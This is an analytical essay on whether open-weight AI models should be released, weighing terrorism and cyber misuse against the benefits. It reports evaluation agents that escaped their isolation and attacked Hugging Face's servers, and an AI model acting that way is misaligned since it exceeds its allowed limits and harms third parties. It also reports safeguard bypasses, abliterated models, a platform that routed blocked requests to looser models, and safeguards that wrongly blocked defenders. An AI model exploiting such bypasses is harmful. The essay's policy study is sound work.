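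Bioterrorism worries him more. But most bioterrorists fail, and the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, "don't scale". He also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he predicts that the government would panic and "ban everything" in response.

Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but thinks their benefits are large enough that supporters deserve the chance to prove him wrong. He does not claim that open weights are safe, but argues that fighting their supporters now would use up all the goodwill that AI safety advocates have and would fail anyway.

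He grants one exception for bioterrorism, which is so rare that, with AI progressing so fast, there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. But he argues that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as it makes them deadlier, and that even if it does not, hacking alone will get people's attention.

### The chance of no warning

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first answer. Suppose that attempts occur at random, on average once every two years, and that open-weight models take six months to go from mild to extreme capability. If the attempts are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none in the interval is:

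P(no attempt) = e^(−attempts per year × years)

This is e^(−0.5 × 0.5), or 78%. If AI also multiplies the number of attempts by ten, the probability falls to e^(−5 × 0.5), or 8%. Waiting is reckless in the first case and a fairly good bet in the second, so Alexander's argument depends on a large and rapid rise in attempts.

| Attempts a year | No warning in 3 months | No warning in 6 months | No warning in 2 years |
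|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no increase) | 88% | 78% | 37% |
| 1 (doubled) | 78% | 61% | 14% |
| 5 (ten times as many) | 29% | 8% | under 0.01% |

There is little evidence for a tenfold rise. Even the doubling that Righetti assumed for people without doctorates was a judgement. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expresses less confidence that smaller wars would increase the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism than that they would raise the success rate.

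However, Righetti's starting rate is higher than the example's. His inputs imply about 2.6 attempts a year now and 5.2 with coaching, which would leave only a 7% chance of no attempts in six months. But most of the people he counts would give up or fail in private, and the same inputs give only a 3% chance that somebody releases a virus in those six months. Governments would therefore have to rely on arrests and failed projects for most of the warnings. If they noticed one attempt in five, the 8% in the example would rise to 61%.

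The chance of a warning also depends on how long attackers need to prepare. Suppose the extra attackers start when the mildly capable model appears and need three months before anyone could notice them. They would then be noticeable only in the second half of the interval, and the chance of no warning rises from 8% to 25%. If they need six months, it returns to 78%. Attackers using the more capable model would also need time to prepare, so the public might still see weak attacks before strong ones, but by then the more capable model's weights would already be in circulation.

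The six-month interval may be too pessimistic, because going from twofold to a thousandfold in six months takes about nine doublings, or one every 20 days. Over two years, the chance of no warning is only 37%, even at the original rate of attempts. But a model that removed the main bottleneck could raise attackers' success suddenly.

### Would the first biological attack be small?

Alexander's anthrax example works because anthrax does not spread from person to person, so a slightly better attack has slightly more victims. A contagious virus may infect a few people and die out, or it may cause an epidemic. Making attackers twice as effective could therefore double the chance of an epidemic without any increase in small attacks that would serve as a warning.

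Righetti assumes that one release in five starts an epidemic, so there is an 80% chance that the first one fails and could serve as a warning. If governments recognised every failed release and could then prevent all later ones, the chance that an epidemic came before a recognised warning would be 20%. If they recognised only half of the failures, the chance would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. These figures are moderately favourable to Alexander, but they assume that the response to a warning works perfectly.

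For other kinds of terrorism, gradual change seems more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Gradual adoption should produce many early incidents, though perhaps none that stands out enough to alarm a government.

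### Recognising a warning

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has recorded more than 30 attacks or plots in which people used AI as an operational assistant, with over 70 associated deaths, according to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*. Those deaths have not led to a general ban on open weights. In November 2026, Meyers was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

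The count suggests that a few deaths are not enough to cause a panic when AI's contribution is unclear. It doesn't show how many of the victims would have survived if the attackers had not had AI. It also doesn't refute Alexander, who was predicting the reaction to a biological attack, which would probably frighten people more than another bombing.

Misuse can also continue for years before outsiders learn of it. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They told her the group had used AI since 2023, including to make its bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. Some said AI had been important in helping them learn to use drones as weapons. She notes that none of this has reached the level of a mass-casualty attack, but warns that small gains can add up to new capabilities.

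Police do sometimes find the connection to AI early. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports that in August 2026 they arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack and said he had allegedly used AI in the planning. Investigators have an advantage if the suspect used a closed model, because its developer can see who is using it and for what, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*. With an open-weight model, they may need to seize the suspect's computer. The incidents most relevant to open weights may therefore be the hardest to recognise.

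Even clear warnings can fail to prompt action. In 2001 the CIA repeatedly told senior US officials that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, but 9/11 still took them by surprise, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy. Officials preoccupied with hostile states had discounted the danger from a terrorist group.

### The first major attack

On 15 October 2026, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published a pre-mortem of a first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. In a pre-mortem, analysts suppose that a failure has already happened and work out what caused it. This one covers mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to an attack, and it ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

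Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained the work in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A "major" event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He named biology, chemistry and cyber as the main concerns, and said attackers would probably use an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He sees a credible risk "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

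The smaller attacks that Alexander expects could fall below the threshold of 50 casualties. If governments reacted to an attack with two deaths as strongly as he predicts, they might prevent the first major one. Otherwise, the first major attack could itself be the warning. Casper hopes the study will help prevent such an attack or, failing that, speed up an informed discussion afterwards to prevent another. The second aim fits Alexander's view of politics, since people who have already studied the causes can make better use of the public's attention.

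Casper, like Alexander, puts open-weight models about six months behind the closed frontier. An attack with a poorly protected closed model could therefore give governments some notice before open-weight models became equally capable. But good safeguards on closed models would make this warning less likely, because the first serious misuse might then come only after a developer had published the weights of an equally capable model.

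### Would a cyberattack warn about biology?

Alexander's second answer, that hacking will get people's attention, already has some support. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban in October on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Alibaba then withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Also in October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

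These changes did not require any deaths, but concern about harm may not have been the only motive. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson says Beijing increasingly treats cyber capabilities as strategic assets. American proposals have also mixed safety with rivalry. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November two Republican committee chairmen called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Their proposal would not affect most private use of open weights.

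A response that targets only hacking may do little about biological risks, because removing a model's offensive cyber skills leaves its knowledge of viruses intact. The main part of the Chinese draft concerns tools for attacking networks and other targets, but the draft might also restrict "world-leading" language models in general, which could cover biological risks. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has warned that AI's biological abilities will soon reach a harmful level.

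A successful cyberattack also doesn't show how close models are to enabling a biological one. An attacker can test an exploit on a computer within minutes, but making a virus requires laboratory work that novices mostly fail at. Casper says that biological and chemical threats are more uncertain because there is less open research on them and there has been no major incident. He does mention an attack in India for which people had asked AI models about making harmful substances such as ricin. Cyberattacks may persuade governments to take AI misuse seriously, but governments would need separate evidence to decide which biological capabilities are too dangerous to release.

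### What can a government do after a warning?

In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos model over fears that it would aid cyberattacks. About two weeks later, it let Anthropic supply the model to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The block came before the Hugging Face incident, so governments do sometimes act without waiting for a disaster. But Mythos was a closed model, so limiting it did not require a fight with the supporters of open weights. The government could also ease the block because one company controlled access.

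The order of events matters more with open weights. If a small attack using a mildly capable model leads governments to stop the release of stronger ones, only the mild model stays in circulation. But if the warning comes after the dangerous model is public, attackers will still have it even if governments ban new releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dangerous model adds a 1% chance of an epidemic each year and adequate defences take five years to build. The added chance of an epidemic over those five years is 4.9%, and a ban on later models would not reduce it.

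Governments would still have some options. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Other measures have to be in place before the crisis. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the advisory firm Gladstone AI, say they expect a deadly AI incident to push the American and Chinese presidents into negotiating a slowdown, but that the technology to verify China's compliance does not yet exist. The incident they imagine is a month-long power cut that kills two million people, so the event that moves governments to act may itself be a large disaster.

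Waiting also carries the risk, which Alexander mentions but does not weigh, that governments will overreact and choose the wrong target. After 9/11, fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States into the Iraq war, although terrorists went on to produce only crude weapons, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could bring unpredictable, heavy-handed rules, including limits on distributing models. People who value open weights might therefore do better with modest rules now than with rules passed in fear after an attack.

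*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests basing restrictions on both demonstrated risk and irreversibility, as a compromise. A developer would face stricter checks before publishing weights than before offering the same model through a closed service, where the developer could still respond to the first sign of misuse. This would be politically easier than a general ban, though supporters of open weights might resist it too. It would require agreement on the checks, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly.

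## Do these objections apply equally to closed models?

The objections apply to closed models too, but not equally. Closed services usually have more users and stronger models, and people get past their safeguards, so widespread small harms and rare catastrophes count against them as well. The main difference is that after release, the developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, repair its safeguards and withdraw it, while nobody can do this for weights that people have already downloaded.

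### The parity reply

Supporters of open weights often reply that an argument which counts equally against closed models is no reason to restrict open ones. Kapoor and colleagues gave an early version of this parity reply in 2024. They warned analysts against assuming that a closed release is safer, urged them to examine how well its safeguards work, and cited research showing that the safeguards of commercial services can fail. The parity reply challenges anyone who raises an objection only against open weights, but it doesn't refute the objection, which may be a good one against both kinds of model.

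The reply became prominent in July 2026, amid reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They argued that open weights let more people find and repair weaknesses, and give defenders models comparable to those attackers use. But they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

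In a reply on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. However, he thought that open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones because developers can do little to restrict, monitor or withdraw them.

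He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. In his view, the tests should show whether open models pose more risk, and nobody should decide this in advance. He added that the testing would have to be global, which would require China's agreement.

Amodei also rejected the claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had written more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Neither side presented data on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

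Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, replied to Amodei that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while its staff test a new model. A closed model is also only a few terabytes of data, so one malicious insider with access could leak it. He argues that developers release open models only after testing them and after similar models have been available through closed services for some time. He concludes that "The real risk is leaks, not releases". But Sanfilippo does not think AI is safe, and he proposes an international safety organisation because no company should judge alone whether its own model is safe enough.

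### A formula for comparing the two

The misuse that a model contributes to depends on three quantities:

effective misuse = attempts × share that gets past safeguards × uplift

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers try to misuse a closed model and 5% get past its safeguards. Only 200 try to misuse an open-weight model, which provides half as much uplift, but its safeguards stop none of them.

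| | Attempts | Share past safeguards | Uplift | Effective misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1,000 | 5% | 1 | 50 |
| Open-weight model | 200 | 100% | 0.5 | 100 |

The open-weight model contributes twice as much misuse as the closed one, although it has a fifth of the attackers and half the uplift. The two would be equal if 10% of attackers got past the closed safeguards. At 20%, the closed model would contribute twice as much as the open one. The result therefore depends on how often closed safeguards fail, so it is not enough to point out that they sometimes do or that closed models have more users.

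The relevant share is the proportion of attackers who eventually succeed, which can be much higher than the success rate of a single try. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 64% chance in twenty. In the example, three tries per attacker would be enough to make the closed model the larger contributor. Account bans help by limiting the number of tries.

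Attackers who fail with the closed model can also switch to the open one. If a fifth of the 950 who fail do so, they add 95 units of misuse, almost as much as the open model's original users. The closed model's safeguards then prevent less harm than they appear to.

A developer deciding how to release one particular model faces a simpler comparison, because the uplift is the same either way. If 1,000 attackers would try a closed version and 5% would get past its safeguards, 50 would succeed, so open release leads to more misuse if more than 50 attackers use the downloaded version. The greater popularity of closed services is a weaker defence of open release here than in a comparison between two different models.

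### Incidents with closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's family of closed models, to carry out autonomous attacks in an espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company has investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now uses this method. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

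Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its strongest models, which have stricter safeguards, although it could have missed some cases. Attackers therefore do not necessarily get the strongest help from closed models, even though the strongest models are closed.

The same report describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people involved were working scientists and that Anthropic could not establish that they intended harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 separate research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity. These efforts were not necessarily malicious, because similar work can lead to vaccines and treatments.

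One case shows both the strengths and the limits of closed safeguards. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filter blocked the request. But it had come through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and, when Claude rejected a request, sent it to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

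Safeguards on closed models also fail in tests. Ma (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other recent models and found all of them highly vulnerable to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, with worst-case safety rates below 6%. Worst-case rates reflect the most effective attacks, so the formula should not use them to estimate the share of ordinary attackers who succeed.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an accident, not misuse by customers. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated, attacked Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier. The incident supports Sanfilippo's point that a model can do damage before anyone releases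 it. It also shows that a developer who can monitor a closed model may still be slow to notice a problem.

### Tests of open-weight models

The evidence on open-weight models comes mostly from tests. In a 2026 study, Guerra's team at RAND found that safeguards were cheap and easy to remove and that the open-weight models it evaluated were comparable in capability to frontier models. Many attackers would not have to remove the safeguards themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models altered to stop refusing requests. Guerra adds that closed models can also be tampered with.

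The non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test.

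The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found more mixed results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. However, the model refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested. SaferAI's finding therefore doesn't mean that the published model helps with everything. But CAISI tested the model with its safeguards in place, and treats the results as a lower bound because people who run the model themselves can remove those safeguards.

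Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The controls seem to have remained weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the controls 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be valuable. If only 64% of attackers got past the open model's safeguards in the earlier example, its misuse would fall from 100 units to 64, still more than the closed model's 50.

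The labels "open" and "closed" also hide large differences between individual models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 open and closed models from ten developers on biology requests that a model should refuse, and the results spanned more than 90 percentage points. An analyst therefore needs results for the specific models being compared, and for an open-weight model also needs to know how it behaves after someone modifies it.

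### How far behind are open-weight models?

The uplift in the formula depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates this gap using 70 short tasks that test particular cyber skills, as well as "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

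On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it used fewer of them, and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected network.

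A later test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, confirmed that such models still trail the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. UK AISI and CAISI still judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

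GLM-5.3 seems to have narrowed the gap between open and closed models again. Fasano and colleagues say that, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it can build complete cyber exploits without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before Fasano and colleagues published their analysis. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its earlier estimate whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

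A lag of a few months gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But the advantage is temporary for any given capability. If the open-weight model in the earlier example caught up with the closed one, its misuse would double to 200 units, and the closed model's misuse would match that only if 20% of attackers got past its safeguards.

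### Why the record leans towards closed models

Most documented misuse in these sources involves closed models, but this is partly because their developers can see it. CBS News notes that the biological cases came to light partly because Anthropic's system is closed. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. No developer could compile a similar list of accounts for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

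The distortion can be large enough to reverse the comparison. In the example, the closed model contributes 50 units of misuse and the open one 100. If the closed developer detects 60% of the closed model's misuse and investigators detect 5% of the open model's, the public record will contain 30 units from the closed model and five from the open one. The closed model will then appear six times as harmful as the open one, although it contributes half as much misuse.

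The record of known misuse also depends on which companies publish what they find. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not typical. A closed developer that looks for misuse and reports it will appear worse than one that does neither. These limits do not prove that much open-model misuse remains hidden, but the small number of known cases is weak evidence that there are few. Until investigators can detect misuse of open and closed models equally well, tests of capability and safeguards are a better basis for comparison.

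### Successive releases

The objection about successive releases applies almost as strongly to closed models. A closed model that adds a little risk also raises the baseline for judging later models, and its developer can release several versions a year. Closed models usually reach a new capability first, so they are often responsible for the initial increase in risk.

Closed models may also speed up the open releases that follow through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has accused companies including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios has made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to The Decoder. If the accusations are true, a closed release can make open models more capable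 a few months later, and a full assessment should count some of that effect against the closed model.

The objections do not apply equally to closed models, because a closed developer can later reduce the risk it has added. If the developer in the example improved its safeguards so that 1% of attackers got through instead of 5%, the closed model's misuse would fall from 50 units to 10. The developer of the open model could publish a safer version, but attackers would keep using the old one. Withdrawing an old closed model achieves less if a newer one offers the same help with equally weak safeguards. The closed developer's advantage therefore depends on whether it makes the improvements.

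### Many users

The objection about small harms multiplied over many users applies most equally to open and closed models. A service with hundreds of millions of users can cause great harm even if very few of them misuse it or receive dangerous advice. The operator may also permit harmful uses, as in the Grok episode.

Closed models have a larger audience, but the lower prices of open models can offset this, especially for attackers who want to make many attempts. AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 71 times for the cost of one Claude run. The DeepSeek model was weaker, and AISI notes that actual computing costs may differ.

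Monitoring is a further advantage for closed models, but only where the operator can recognise misuse. A filter may miss an attacker who presents the work as ordinary security testing, and it may block a legitimate user. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable mistook its analysis for an attempted attack, CBS News reports. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes the company's turn to an open-weight model. A comparison that counts only blocked attackers would leave out the harm done when safeguards stop defenders from working.

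### Leaks, accidents and recall

Closed models have the same kind of tail risk as open ones, and the risk may be larger while closed models remain more capable. Sanfilippo's warning about leaks should be taken seriously because a stolen model could be as impossible to recall as a published one. Meta has already lost control of restricted weights, with its first LLaMA model. Kapoor and colleagues cite that model's release in March 2023 as evidence that developers can't reliably enforce limits on who uses weights they have shared.

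But a closed model may never leak. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a leak is 5%. Keeping the model closed then leads to less expected harm from uncontrolled copies than publishing it, unless a leak would do more than 20 times as much damage as publication. Sanfilippo has some reason to think a leak would be worse, because the stolen model might be one its developer never intended to publish or had not finished testing. The thieves might also keep it to themselves, which would limit the number of users but make the theft harder to notice.

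Open release also doesn't remove the risks inside laboratories. A company that publishes its models still has to train and test them first, so it can have the same kind of accident as OpenAI, and somebody could steal its next model before release. Leaks and accidents are good reasons for stricter security and supervision in every laboratory. They show that closed development is dangerous, but they don't make publishing the weights later any safer.

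The difference between open and closed models is clearest after a first incident. Suppose a model contributes ten units of harm a month and the first serious case comes to light after three months. If the developer can then stop 80% of further misuse, the first-year total is 48 units (30 before the discovery and 18 after). If nobody can stop any of it, the total is 120. Özcan and colleagues warn that the dangers of open weights may become clear only after a major misuse, when the ability to intervene would matter most.

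A closed developer's control is imperfect, as the operator who returned under new identities shows, but it can be very fast. In June 2026, the US government required an export licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam describes.

### Single points of failure

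The June shutdown also supports the signatories' warning about relying on a few closed providers. One government decision cut off every customer at once, including those who used the models for defence. Open weights are clearly better in this respect, since an organisation with its own copy can keep using it whatever happens to the developer.

Kapoor and colleagues also discuss "monoculture", in which many products depend on the same underlying model and so share its weaknesses. They compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that put a large share of the world's computers at risk because so many used processors from the same makers. They suggest that open models may reduce this danger because users can adapt them in different ways. This benefit is less certain than continuity of access, because thousands of adapted versions of one popular open model may inherit the same flaw, and the model's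 developer cannot repair them.

The Hugging Face case suggests that a backup doesn't have to be the most powerful model available. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models when the company used it against agents from one of the leading laboratories. A policy that delayed the open release of the most dangerous models, but not slightly older ones, could preserve much of this protection. Sanfilippo's objection to limiting access would still apply during the delay. Volunteers who maintain open-source software but are not in a programme for trusted defenders would have to search for flaws without the best tools while some attackers already had them.

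### What would equal testing involve?

Amodei proposes testing open and closed models alike, which addresses the parity reply because closed models would get no exemption. However, the same test may not suit both. An evaluator can reasonably test a closed model with the filters its users will face, but also has to test modified versions of an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) find in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluations mostly suit closed deployment and do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed criteria, and most met none.

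A fair standard could set the same limit on expected harm for open and closed models and still require stronger evidence before an open release, because a mistake would be harder to correct.

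## Do tail-risk arguments against open release prove too much?

Tail-risk arguments against open release prove too much if they rely on the mere possibility of a catastrophe, because almost any useful technology could contribute to one. They are stronger if they are based on an estimate of how much a release would raise the probability of catastrophe, and on a comparison of the added harm with the downsides of withholding the model. Estimates of both are weak, and the downsides of withholding could also include catastrophes.

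### The argument and what else it would forbid

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Releasing the model's weights has some chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be vast.
3. No ordinary benefit can outweigh any chance of so much harm.
4. Therefore, the developer should not release the weights.

The first premise requires only a chance above zero. Search engines, biology textbooks and general-purpose computers meet that condition, since any of them might give an attacker the missing piece of a plan. A closed model meets it too, since it could leak or help someone who gets past its safeguards. Hardly anyone would give up all of these, so at least one premise must be wrong. The third is the obvious candidate because it treats a one-in-a-trillion chance like a one-in-ten chance.

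Righetti's inputs, for example, imply a roughly 0.12% chance each year that some biologist with a doctorate starts an epidemic, or 3,000 expected deaths. By the third premise, universities should stop training biologists. Nobody proposes this, because biologists also develop vaccines and treatments. Deciding whether to restrict an activity therefore requires weighing its benefits, even when its catastrophic risk has been quantified.

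Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made this charge early in the debate about open models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device such as a computer or a pen will never cause harm. A rule demanding that guarantee for AI models would therefore keep the full models from everyone outside a few companies. In a later passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard compared the maker of a model to the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor. The AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that people would not let a government restrict groceries, electricity, speech or the web without strong evidence of a particular harm.

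Howard would regulate risky uses of AI and hold the people who misuse it liable. This works well for fraud, where punishment can deter offenders and victims can sometimes recover their money, but badly for an epidemic, because no court could compensate millions of victims and the attacker might not care about punishment. Howard also suggests securing sensitive equipment, such as machines that make DNA, which would help against epidemics whichever model an attacker used.

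The comparison with textbooks was more convincing when models mostly repeated what textbooks contain. Researchers writing for Princeton Engineering (2024) reported very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or tools without AI. But a model, unlike a textbook, can answer questions. A writer for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could not understand the results, but the chatbot Claude could at least explain the terms. Such help may still add little to an attacker's chance of success, but the numbered argument ignores how much it adds, and that amount is the difference between a model and a textbook.

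### Precautionary principles

Philosophers and lawyers raised the same objection against precautionary principles, which hold roughly that it is better to be safe than sorry. A well-known version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

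*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) describes the philosopher Neil Manson's 2002 analysis of such principles. He found the same three parts in each: a damage condition, which describes the feared harm; a knowledge condition, which states how much evidence is needed that the activity would cause that harm; and a remedy, which can be anything from more research to a ban. In what he called the "catastrophe principle", the harm is catastrophic and the knowledge condition is met if that harm is merely possible. The numbered argument has this form, with non-release as the remedy.

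Manson objected that precautions might also lead to a catastrophe, so the principle forbids them too. His objection resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal suffering outweighs anything they would give up in life by believing. The reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, publishing a model's weights might help to start a pandemic, but withholding them might prevent scientists from stopping one. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both publishing the weights and withholding them.

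Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a broader version of this point, arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some risk. He accepts ordinary caution, such as buying smoke alarms or spending public money to prevent unlikely disasters. But Sunstein argues that people think the strong principle gives guidance only because they overlook some of the risks. They may focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability, or notice the dangers of a new technology but not those of regulating it.

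A stricter knowledge condition, under which the principle applies only when there is good evidence of a threat, avoids the paralysis. But Turner and Hartzell point out that the principle may then no longer apply to the uncertain cases it was invented for. For open weights, a rule that required proof that a model could cause an epidemic might take effect only after one had happened.

They also separate four kinds of precaution, three of which are missing from the numbered argument. A developer can abstain by not releasing the model. Others can make the harm less likely, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, or limit its scale, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment. Governments can also prepare to repair the damage. Even if the first three premises were true, they would not show that abstaining is better than the alternatives.

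### Narrower principles

Sunstein later defended a more limited rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. It recommends precautions against worst-case outcomes when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people underestimate the expected harm of enormous losses. Politicians also tend to delay precautions that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. Sunstein distinguishes risk, where analysts can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and thinks uncertainty about a catastrophe can justify extra caution. The principle still requires regulators to consider the burdens of precautions and the new dangers they create.

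This principle applies fairly well to open weights if a model could help novices start an epidemic, because the possible harm is catastrophic and analysts disagree widely about its probability. But the principle supports precautions in general, so a ban on release would have to be compared with less burdensome measures. Testing models before release and screening DNA synthesis orders would probably come first, and justifying a ban would require evidence that these measures leave too much danger.

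In 2014 Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and others proposed a different limit: reserving precaution for harms that can spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. For most other harms, they would keep ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They thought genetically modified crops met their conditions but nuclear power did not, because a reactor accident does most of its damage locally.

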